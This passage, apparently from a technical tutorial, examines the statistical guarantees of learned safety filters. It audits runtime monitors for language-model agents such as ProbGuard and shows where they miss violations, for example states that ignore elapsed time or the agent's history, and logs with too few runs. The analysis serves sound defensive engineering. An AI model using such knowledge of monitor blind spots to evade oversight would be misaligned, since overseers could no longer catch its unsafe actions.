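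For the rice, the camera scored 0.962 because spills are clearly visible once they happen. Detecting a prediction gap requires testing forecasts, so Kim and colleagues ran each model forward for 16 steps without new images and compared its safety forecasts with what happened. As with accuracy, averaging over all cases hid most of the difference between the two rice models. They were almost equally good overall, but where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

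### Remedies that cost caution

Kim and colleagues also tried to make the camera-only filters safer without adding a sensor to the deployed robot. For the wax task, they trained a model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the information score stayed low, at 0.15, because ordinary images still don't show temperature. The filter had learned to lift the pan, but not precisely when. On the infrared scale, 0.75 counted as overheating. This filter intervened at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter with infrared input, and its timing varied much more.

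For the rice, they kept the model and changed the threshold at which the filter blocks a pour. They recorded 50 pours that ended in a spill and the failure probability the model had predicted for each. To let through at most about 12% of spills, they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 values. If a new spill arises under the same conditions, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most 6/51, or 0.118. This method, called conformal calibration, works for any model, good or bad, provided the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

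The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter allowed 14% of the pours, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the filter with the poorer model refused far more harmless actions as a result.

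### Measuring the overlap

Mootz and colleagues measure how much needless caution a latent state causes in a filter. Their method requires only logged actions labeled safe or hazardous by outcome. A neural encoder almost never produces the same latent state twice, so they group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

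Suppose a log contains 100 safe actions and 20 hazards. Cell 1 holds 60 safe actions and no hazards, cell 2 holds 30 safe actions and one hazard, and cell 3 holds 10 safe actions and 19 hazards. To refuse every logged hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells 2 and 3, including the 40 safe actions in them. It can accept cell 1, so the overlap, 40% here, is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while still refusing every logged hazard. The same argument holds for any number of cells.

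They applied the measure to a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. In each episode a block sits in a random place. It is plainly visible in the images, but the ball's recorded position and speed don't reveal it. An action consists of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The researchers compared three latent states:

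- the planner's own, from a world model trained without safety labels
- one from the same kind of world model, with prediction of the safety labels added to its training
- one from a separate, smaller encoder trained only to predict safety.

They then trained the same type of classifier on each and calibrated it to accept at most 2% of hazards.

A direct test of whether each latent state keeps the block's position used 600 scene pairs. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball, speed and action, and differ only in the position of the block, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

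| Latent state | Overlap | Scene pairs separated | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained jointly on safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planner's encoder had lost almost all information about the block. The two scenes of a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together in its latent space than hazardous scenes from different pairs. Its training included the action-reconstruction task of Toso and colleagues, but no action moves the block. The images did contain the information, because the separate encoder received the same images and retained it.

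*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) uses similar pairs to test world models of smartphone screens. Two identical screens can lead to different results because the app has a hidden state that the image doesn't show. The paper reports that inferring this state from the interaction history improved the models' predictions without retraining.

The overlap depends heavily on the number of cells. The table uses 100 groups of latent states. With 50 groups, the separate encoder's overlap rises to 0.52–0.54. With 200, it falls to 0.37, and the planner's falls to 0.84–0.86. If the cells were so small that each contained a single logged action, the overlap would be 0 for every encoder, including one that had dropped the block. The measure can therefore rank encoders only at the same resolution, and a low value alone doesn't show that an encoder is good. At all three resolutions, the separate encoder had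 a much lower overlap than the other two.

The overlap does not limit the filters in the table either, because their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. The filter on the planner's latent state refused 30% of safe actions, far below its overlap of 96%. But if an engineer used these cells as the states of a Markov model, labelling a cell and action unsafe whenever the log contains a hazard there would rule out almost every safe action.

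The refusal rates also depend on how easily a small classifier can use each latent state. When the same classifier received the simulator's full state, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder, even though the full state is missing no information. The poor result for joint training comes from one training run in one maze, so it is weak evidence against that design in general.

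### An average guarantee and one class of danger

The filter on the planner's latent state met its target, accepting 1.8% of all hazards, yet it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. Both figures can be true because the conformal guarantee is an average over all hazards. For illustration, suppose that a tenth of the hazards involve the block, and that the filter accepts 15.3% of those and 0.3% of the rest. The overall rate is then

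0.1 × 0.153 + 0.9 × 0.003 = 0.018.

The filter does well on walls, which it can infer from the ball's position, and this makes up for its blindness to the block.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. A doctor's predictions can be right for 95% of patients on average and for none of the patients under 25. If a guarantee allows errors in a share α of all cases, the error rate within a group that makes up a share q of those cases can be as high as α/q. With α at 2%, the filter could miss every hazard of a type that makes up 2% of all hazards.

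Calibrating the whole filter to a miss rate of 0.2% guarantees a miss rate of at most 2% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the hazards. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method that protects every group of a given size can do essentially better than this. In the maze, the filter on the planner's latent state refused 67% of safe actions at that level, up from 30%. With the separate encoder, refusals rose from 16% to 28%.

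Calibration can be less wasteful if the engineer can name the groups in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a separate threshold for each group gives each group its own guarantee. But a filter can use the right threshold only if it can identify the present case's group, and the planner's latent state does not indicate whether a block is near. The engineer could calibrate on block hazards alone and apply the stricter threshold everywhere, but the filter would then refuse more often. This approach requires at least 49 recorded block hazards for a 2% target, and it protects only against dangers that someone has thought of.

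The results were more mixed when the planner drove the ball. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The filter on its own latent state cut collisions to about 4% of episodes, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals because the filter often stopped the ball altogether. With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals and collided in about 7% of episodes. Most of those collisions were with walls, which the ball hit more often than with the other filters. The 2% guarantee does not formally cover these runs, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions and the planner proposes different ones.

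### Margins for the real system

Some filters rely on a proof instead of statistical calibration. The proof uses a barrier function φ(z), which is positive where the latent state z counts as safe. In the latent model, the controller keeps φ from falling faster than the rate αφ, so φ slows down as it approaches 0 and never crosses it. The real system doesn't follow the model exactly, and *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the margin this requires. Let γ be the largest difference between the latent state's real rate of change and the model's, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. The model error can then reduce φ by at most Lγ per unit of time. Once φ has fallen to −Lγ/α, the controller's correction is at least as strong as the worst error, so φ can't fall any further.

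In an example from Lutkus and colleagues, a car has to stay at least 4.5 units from another car while a disturbance pushes them together at a speed of up to 1. With α = 2 and L = 1, the margin is 0.5, so the controller aims for a distance of 5. In simulation, the car reached its goal without coming too close. Here the latent state contains the cars' relative position, so it determines the distance between them exactly. For other encoders, Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe concrete state maps to it. If the encoder has dropped information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones, there may be no latent states that count as safe.

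Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, put a number on that loss. Let h(x) measure the true safety of concrete state x, for instance its distance from danger. The engineer picks a reference state in each fibre and makes sure that φ does not overstate its safety. The fibre defect D is the furthest that h can drop between the reference state and any other reachable state in the same fibre. True safety is then never below

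−(Lγ/α + D),

and the engineer has to build both margins into the barrier. For the pump, take h to be the probability of surviving five steps and a fresh pump as the reference. The cell "running" then has a defect of about 0.53, the difference between a fresh pump and a worn one.

The first margin can be 0 while the second is infinite. Mootz and colleagues give the example of a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to each side. Their encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed, which can be forecast without knowing where the cart is, so the model error is exactly 0. In two runs with identical latent histories, the cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the other. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares predicted latent states with those inferred from new observations and becomes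 more cautious as the differences grow. It guards against a poor predictor, but it would have found no difference in either run.

A dropped variable does less harm if it settles on its own, because states that map to the same latent state can then differ only by a limited amount. Mootz and colleagues prove for linear systems, under some technical conditions, that no continuous function of the latent state can certify safety if the dropped variable can grow without changing the latent state and safety keeps falling as it grows. Including earlier latent states doesn't help, because those histories are also identical for different values of the variable.

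They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with a requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. This requirement reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where true safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the edge. It did not reduce the model error, which was slightly higher on average. After both margins were subtracted, the estimated bound still indicated safety in a region of the track for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that they could compare.

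All but one of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the controllers differed in what an engineer could hope to prove about them rather than in how they behaved. Mootz and colleagues offer the defects for diagnosis only, because they are estimates from logged states and can be too low or too high. Computing them also required the cart's true position. A team with only camera images would first need another way to measure the quantity it suspects the encoder has dropped, at least during testing.

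## Auditing a finished model, with a monitor for AI agents as the example

A finished guarantee can usually be reduced to the claim that, with some stated confidence, the probability of an unsafe event is at most p. A reader who has the supporting documents can test that claim with six questions. They are best asked in this order, because a narrow interval is useless if the states can't express the requirement.

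1. What do the states record? The evidence is the abstraction map itself, as code or as a full list of predicates.
2. What do the states omit that affects the future? The evidence is a list of everything that can change the next step, such as wear, weather, elapsed time or an agent's earlier messages, with a note of which items the log contains. Tests of whether earlier cells help predict the next one add to it.
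3. Can the states express the requirement? The evidence is a translation of the requirement into a set of cells, with a check that no cell mixes safe and unsafe concrete states. A deadline needs a clock or a counter. For a learned encoder, the overlap between safe and hazardous logged actions gives a rough warning.
4. Who collected the data, and under which policy? The evidence is a record of the controller's version, the environments, the starting conditions and the number of visits to each cell.
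5. What do the intervals cover? The evidence is the formula, the unit that it counts as one independent trial (a step, a frame or a whole run), and the rule for stopping data collection.
6. What bounds the variation within cells? The evidence is a proof, a known physical constant, or experiments that start the system in different concrete states of one cell. A fitted curve like the one in the braking study is weaker evidence, because its shape is itself an assumption.

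### A monitor that predicts violations

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents in which a language model chooses each action, such as opening a drawer or switching on a stove. The monitor learns a Markov chain from an agent's past runs. During a new run, it uses the chain to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe.

An expert supplies the predicates, and a cell is one combination of yes-or-no answers, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ cells. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision. The program then counts transitions in the logged runs and applies Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert allows. If a cell has N logged departures, k of them to cell c′, and m permitted successors, the estimated probability of moving to c′ is

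(k + 1) / (N + m).

With 20 departures and four permitted successors, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, or about 0.04. Smoothing keeps unseen transitions possible in the chain, but it isn't a safety margin. If five of ten departures led to an unsafe cell, smoothing lowers the estimated probability of entering that cell from 0.5 to 6/14, or about 0.43.

At each step, the monitor looks up P_safe, the chain's probability of never reaching an unsafe cell from the current one. It intervenes when P_safe falls below a threshold θ, so with θ = 0.9 an estimate of 0.86 triggers an intervention. The monitor can halt the agent or add to the prompt a warning that gives the rule at risk, the current cell and the dangerous transition.

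Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with an agent running on the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

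They also tested the monitor on Apollo, driving software that contains no language model, in seven simulated scenarios that end in a traffic violation or a collision. At θ = 0.3, the monitor gave a warning before every violation and raised no false alarms. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios and was under a second in three of them. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%.

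Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in LLM agents. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, citing the household result, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

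### Ten minutes away from the stove

One rule in *ProbGuard* is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The states record whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the elapsed time has reached the limit. They can express the rule because the forbidden situation has its own state. But they don't record how many minutes have passed, so an agent that left a moment ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago.

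An example shows the effect on the monitor. Suppose the agent makes one trip out of the kitchen with the stove on, returns with probability 0.2 in each minute away, and breaks the rule if it is still away after ten minutes. When it leaves, its probability of breaking the rule is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. An average trip spends 4.46 minutes in the cell "away, under the limit", so a chain learned from unlimited data without smoothing gives the agent a probability of 0.2 per minute of returning and 0.024 of breaking the rule. From that cell, the chain's probability that the agent ever breaks the rule is 0.024/0.224, or 0.11, however long the agent has been away.

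| Minutes already away | True probability of breaking the rule | Probability in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

With θ = 0.7, a monitor that had the true probabilities would intervene after five minutes, but one that uses the chain would never intervene before the violation. With θ = 0.9, the monitor that uses the chain would intervene on every trip as soon as the agent left. No threshold makes it intervene at five minutes, because its estimate doesn't change while the agent is away.

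The two columns agree at the start of a run, and would even if the agent's behaviour were far from Markov. If all logged runs start in the same cell and continue until they end safely or unsafely, a chain built from plain frequencies gives a probability of an unsafe ending exactly equal to the share of logged runs that ended unsafely. This is because every arrival in a cell is followed by a departure, so the chain's expected number of visits to each cell equals the average number in the log. The agreement doesn't extend to predictions with a deadline or to predictions from the middle of a run, which are the ones a monitor needs.

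For three traffic rules, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do record elapsed time. The yellow-light rule, for example, gives the car 100 control cycles of a tenth of a second each to stop. They pair the learned chain with a counter that starts when the rule applies, drops by one each cycle, and signals a violation if it reaches zero. The same counter would give the right answers for the stove in the calculation above, where the probability of returning is the same in every minute.

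A counter tracks elapsed time for checking the requirement, but it doesn't make the learned probabilities depend on that time. If every errand took exactly six minutes, the agent would never break the stove rule. But the chain would learn a return probability of 1/6 per minute, and adding the counter would then give a violation probability of (5/6)¹⁰, or about 0.16.

### The agent's history

The cells leave out more than elapsed time. A language model's prompt usually contains the earlier instructions, actions and results, so two agents in the same cell can have different prompts. For example, one user may have mentioned the stove twice and another not at all. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues write that the agent chooses actions by a policy that depends on the interaction history.

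Their guarantee nevertheless compares the learned chain with an unknown true Markov chain. They call a learned chain PAC-correct if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling, its probability of satisfying the requirement is within ε of the true chain's. If the next cell depends on earlier cells as well as the current one, there may be no true Markov chain on these cells, as with the pump log.

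The researchers list the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of their results. They note that a coarse abstraction can omit delayed effects or dependence on history, which makes the risk estimates inaccurate. They state that the PAC guarantee does not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction, and they do not bound the variation within a cell. An engineer could look for that variation by starting the agent many times in the same cell, with different conversations and elapsed times, and comparing how often it breaks the rule.

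The chain also describes how the agent behaved without the monitor, because the researchers collected the runs beforehand and didn't update the chain during monitoring. A warning in the prompt is meant to change the agent's behaviour, so after the first warning the agent may no longer follow the policy the chain describes. Replacing the language model would also change the policy.

### Thirty runs and the PAC condition

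With smoothing, the PAC guarantee requires the number of logged departures n from every cell to satisfy

n ≥ (1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (q − 2ε/3)²].

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of cells, and q is the largest distance between 1/2 and any of the cell's transition frequencies. The conditioning number B bounds how much small errors in the transitions can grow in the final answer. Suppose a system stays where it is with probability 0.998 per step and moves to danger or to safety with probability 0.001 each. It ends in danger with probability 0.5. If the learned probabilities are 0.0015 for danger and 0.0005 for safety, each off by only 0.0005, the computed probability of ending in danger becomes 0.75.

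For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report B values of 1 to 481 in the household tasks and a requirement of 530 to about 100,000 runs. With B = 481, the formula implies more than 12 million departures from each cell, so 100,000 runs looks too few unless each run visits every cell over a hundred times. In the driving scenarios, the car stays in the same cell in more than 99.9% of control cycles, and B is between 10 million and 100 million. The researchers therefore dropped smoothing there and used plain frequencies, which they say require 185 to 1,016 runs. But the theorem behind that smaller requirement covers only the probability of failure from the start of a run, not the predictions that the monitor makes along the way.

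The experiments used 30 runs for each task or scenario, which the researchers acknowledge is too few for either guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 independent runs determine a single failure probability only to within 0.25, at 95% confidence. The household runs may also provide less information than 30 independent runs would. The language model ran at temperature 0, where it picks its most probable next word, so repeated runs of one task can be nearly identical.

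Other monitors for agents depend on the cells in the same way. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that learns a Markov decision process while the agent works, using states that developers define by hand. Koohestani notes that this kind of monitoring can't prove anything about paths that no run has taken, and suggests using ideas from partially observable models to automate the choice of states.

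A successor, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), chooses the states automatically, using a decision tree that picks the predicates most informative about which tool the agent will call next. The tree may therefore group situations that lead to the same next call but differ in danger. In a test on simulated file operations, the system raised many false alarms about unusual ratios of reads to writes. The researchers attribute these to states that group too much together, and they have not yet implemented the step that would split such states. The system also treats transitions that never occurred as impossible. It can warn when the lowest failure probability over the agent's possible choices of tool is too high, but a safety bound would need the highest.

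### Checks on the log

Even without a bound on within-cell variation, an engineer can look for signs that the cells leave something out. One way is to compare the chain's predictions with those of a second-order model, which uses the previous cell as well as the current one. Suppose a coding agent's tests have just failed. In 200 logged cases, the agent had edited the code before the failed run, and the next run passed 40% of the time. In another 200, it had rerun the tests without changing anything, and the next run passed 10% of the time. The chain predicts 25% for both, and the 30-percentage-point difference is about seven times its standard error.

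With 16 cells, there are up to 256 pairs of successive cells. If an engineer runs this test on every pair at the 5% level, about 13 will look suspicious by chance, and rare pairs will have too few visits to reveal anything. Statistical significance also doesn't measure how wrong the final answer is. Recomputing the probability of danger with the second-order model is more useful, because a large change shows that the missing history matters.

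Another check is whether the time that runs spend in a cell fits the model. In a Markov chain, the probability of leaving a cell is the same at every step, so the length of a stay follows a geometric distribution. A yellow light that always lasts three seconds, or 30 control cycles, doesn't fit that distribution. A chain with the correct average stay gives the light a 0.29 probability of changing within the first second and a 0.13 probability of lasting more than six. These errors matter most when the requirement has a deadline. For the pump, this check means plotting the failure rate by age.

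The most direct check is to compare multi-step predictions with whole runs held out of the training data. The runs have to be whole because steps from the same run can share a hidden condition. The comparison should cover several horizons and several points within a run. For the stove, a comparison at departure would show no error, but one after nine minutes would show an observed rate of 0.80 against a prediction of 0.11. Only 13% of trips last that long, so 1,000 held-out trips would supply about 134 such cases, and 30 would supply about four.

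The household results allow a rough check of this kind on ProbGuard itself. With θ = 0.9, the monitor halts every run whose estimated probability of a violation rises above 0.1. If the estimates were right, at most 10% of the runs it never halted could end unsafely, because a correct probability doesn't drift up or down on average. Among runs that begin with an estimate of at most 0.1, the ones the monitor later halts have an estimate above 0.1 at that moment, so fewer than 10% of the others can end unsafely.

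Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed runs in the table add up to 100%, so the 87% of runs at θ = 0.9 that are in neither group were presumably halted. Of the remaining 13%, a fifth were unsafe, twice the permitted 10%. But the percentages fit a total of 192 runs, with only 5 unsafe and 20 completed. Even if the true unsafe share were 10%, chance alone would produce at least 5 unsafe runs out of 25 about one time in ten. The discrepancy therefore justifies collecting more runs but doesn't prove an error. At the other three thresholds, the unsafe share was within the limit.

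Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call their risk estimates well calibrated. In their example, a left turn, the estimated collision risk for a slow car rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle with priority is present. The risk should rise in that case, but showing that the estimates are calibrated requires counting outcomes to check that about 47% of cases with a 47% estimate end in a collision.

None of these checks can show what happens in a state that no run has visited. A situation that arises in 9.5% of runs still has a 5% chance of being absent from a log of 30 runs. The algorithm printed in *ProbGuard* builds its chain from the cells that appear in the log, although the accompanying text allows every combination of predicates. If no logged run reached the unsafe cell and the chain leaves it out, P_safe is 1 everywhere.

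The checks also can't detect a hidden condition that was the same in every logged run, such as the app version, or one that leaves no trace in the recorded cells before the failure. Held-out runs collected under the old policy don't show how the hidden states will mix under a new policy.

### Statistics on whole runs

An engineer who needs only the failure probability per run can estimate it without cells, by running the complete system many times under the intended conditions and counting the failures. If the failure probability per run is p, the probability of no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 3,000, this falls to 5% at p = 0.001, so 3,000 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 0.001. One failure in 3,000 runs raises this limit to about 0.0016.

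This bound does not require the Markov property. Wear, fog and the agent's conversation can affect the outcome in any way, as long as these conditions occur with the same frequencies in the test runs as in real use. However, the bound covers only one policy, one horizon and one environment, and it averages over the starting states. If staff change the replacement schedule or a developer changes the prompt, a new set of test runs is needed.

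The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs come from 100 days with 30 runs each, and the weather on a given day determines the outcome of all 30, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs. The limit is then about 0.03.

For rare failures, the number of runs needed becomes impractical. Showing that a failure probability is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. A Markov model can do this with far less data if the failure is a sequence of less rare steps. Suppose a failure requires three events in a row, each with probability 0.01 given the one before. A few tens of thousands of visits to each stage are enough to estimate the three probabilities well, and their product is one in a million. But multiplying them is valid only if the states capture everything that links the events. If a single hidden condition with probability 0.01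 causes all three events, the failure probability is 0.01.

An engineer can also use a model to estimate things that can't be found by counting runs, such as what happens over an unlimited horizon or under another policy. But for the probability that a run from the usual start ends in failure, a chain built from plain frequencies only reproduces the share of failed runs in the log. The engineer can therefore test a model against whole-run statistics on questions that both can address, before relying on it for the rest.

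### Refining the cells with new runs

In *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) used new runs of the real system to decide when to split a cell. Their program checks whether the probability of reaching a bad state is at most a limit r. It starts with only the predicates in the requirement and learns a Markov chain from a log.

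If the chain exceeds the limit, the program extracts a set of paths to the bad state whose total probability in the chain is above r. It then samples new runs until a statistical test decides whether those paths are really that likely. If they are, it reports a violation. Otherwise, it looks for the transition whose probability in the chain most exceeds its frequency in the log. It fits a linear classifier to separate the concrete states that made this transition from those that didn't, adds the classifier as a new predicate, and learns a new chain.

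Every chain learned on the coarsest cells gave a probability of 1, although the true probabilities in the 13 test configurations were between about 0.09 and 0.64. The table shows four of the configurations. For the water plant, the true value is an estimate from a long simulation.

| System | True probability | Coarsest cells | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity protocol, smallest version | 0.146 | 1 | 0.155 |
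| Logic circuit, third version | 0.270 | 1 | 0.146 |
| Water treatment plant, second version | 0.139 | 1 | 0.141 |
| Water treatment plant, third version | 0.333 | 1 | 0.227 |

Refinement brought the estimates much closer to the true probabilities, but two of these four still ended up well below them. The procedure tests a chain against new runs only when the chain breaks the limit. When a chain meets the limit, the program stops and reports success, even if the chain underestimates the probability. The refined circuit model would have passed a limit of 0.2, although the true probability was 0.27. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues set each limit 20% above the true probability, so every requirement was true and the results can't show how often the method accepts a false one. They state that the property is verified provided the model is correct. A set of independent whole runs at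 the end would test the accepted model too.

Like the automaton learner of Ronca and colleagues, the learning step can also add memory, by giving histories that end in the same cell separate states if their futures differ enough. The required difference is large, though. For two histories with N occurrences each, even the setting most inclined to separate them has a threshold of

2 · √(6 · ln N / N).

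This threshold is 0.15 for N = 10,000 and 0.41 for N = 1,000. For N = 100 it is above 1, so no difference in probability can reach it. With a short log, histories that end in the same cell therefore usually share a state, even if earlier events affect what happens next.

### Choosing a remedy

When the audit finds that a cell groups cases with different futures, the right repair depends on what the log contains and what the engineer can prove.

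| What the audit finds | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The log records the missing variable | Split the cell by that variable | Fewer visits to each cell |
| The log omits the variable, but earlier observations reveal it | Add memory, such as a timer or the last few cells | More states, and weak estimates for rare histories |
| Observations don't reveal the variable, but a proof or separate tests limit its effect | Widen the intervals to cover every case | A looser bound for the harmless cases |
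| Nothing limits the variable's effect | Narrow the claim, or install a sensor | No guarantee outside the tested conditions |

These remedies can be combined. The stove agent has a clock, so an engineer can replace the cell "away, under the limit" with ten one-minute cells. With thirty trips, the last cell would get only about four visits. The engineer could collect more trips, or merge the minutes whose return rates look alike and widen the interval for each merged group. If the widened interval is estimated from the same few trips, it also needs a margin for sampling error.

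Widening is also safer when a calculation multiplies probabilities that may not be independent. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper limits on the probability that an agent breaks a security policy. These limits hold however the uncertain predicates are correlated. If personal data leaks only when two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of cases, the limit must be 0.01, not the 0.0001 that independence would give, because both may miss the same cases, as with the car's five pictures in fog. If that limit is too high to be useful, the engineer needs data on how often both detectors miss the same case.

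Adding memory is worth trying before widening when early observations reveal the hidden variable, as they do with fog. Splitting is the wrong choice when the new cells would be almost empty.

Narrowing the claim often loses less than it seems to. ProbGuard's data support the claim that, on these household tasks and with this language model, adding warnings to the prompt cut the share of unsafe runs from 41% to 14%. This result comes from counting outcomes, so it holds even if the chain that triggers the warnings is wrong. The data can't support a guarantee that an agent in a given cell will stay safe with probability 0.9.
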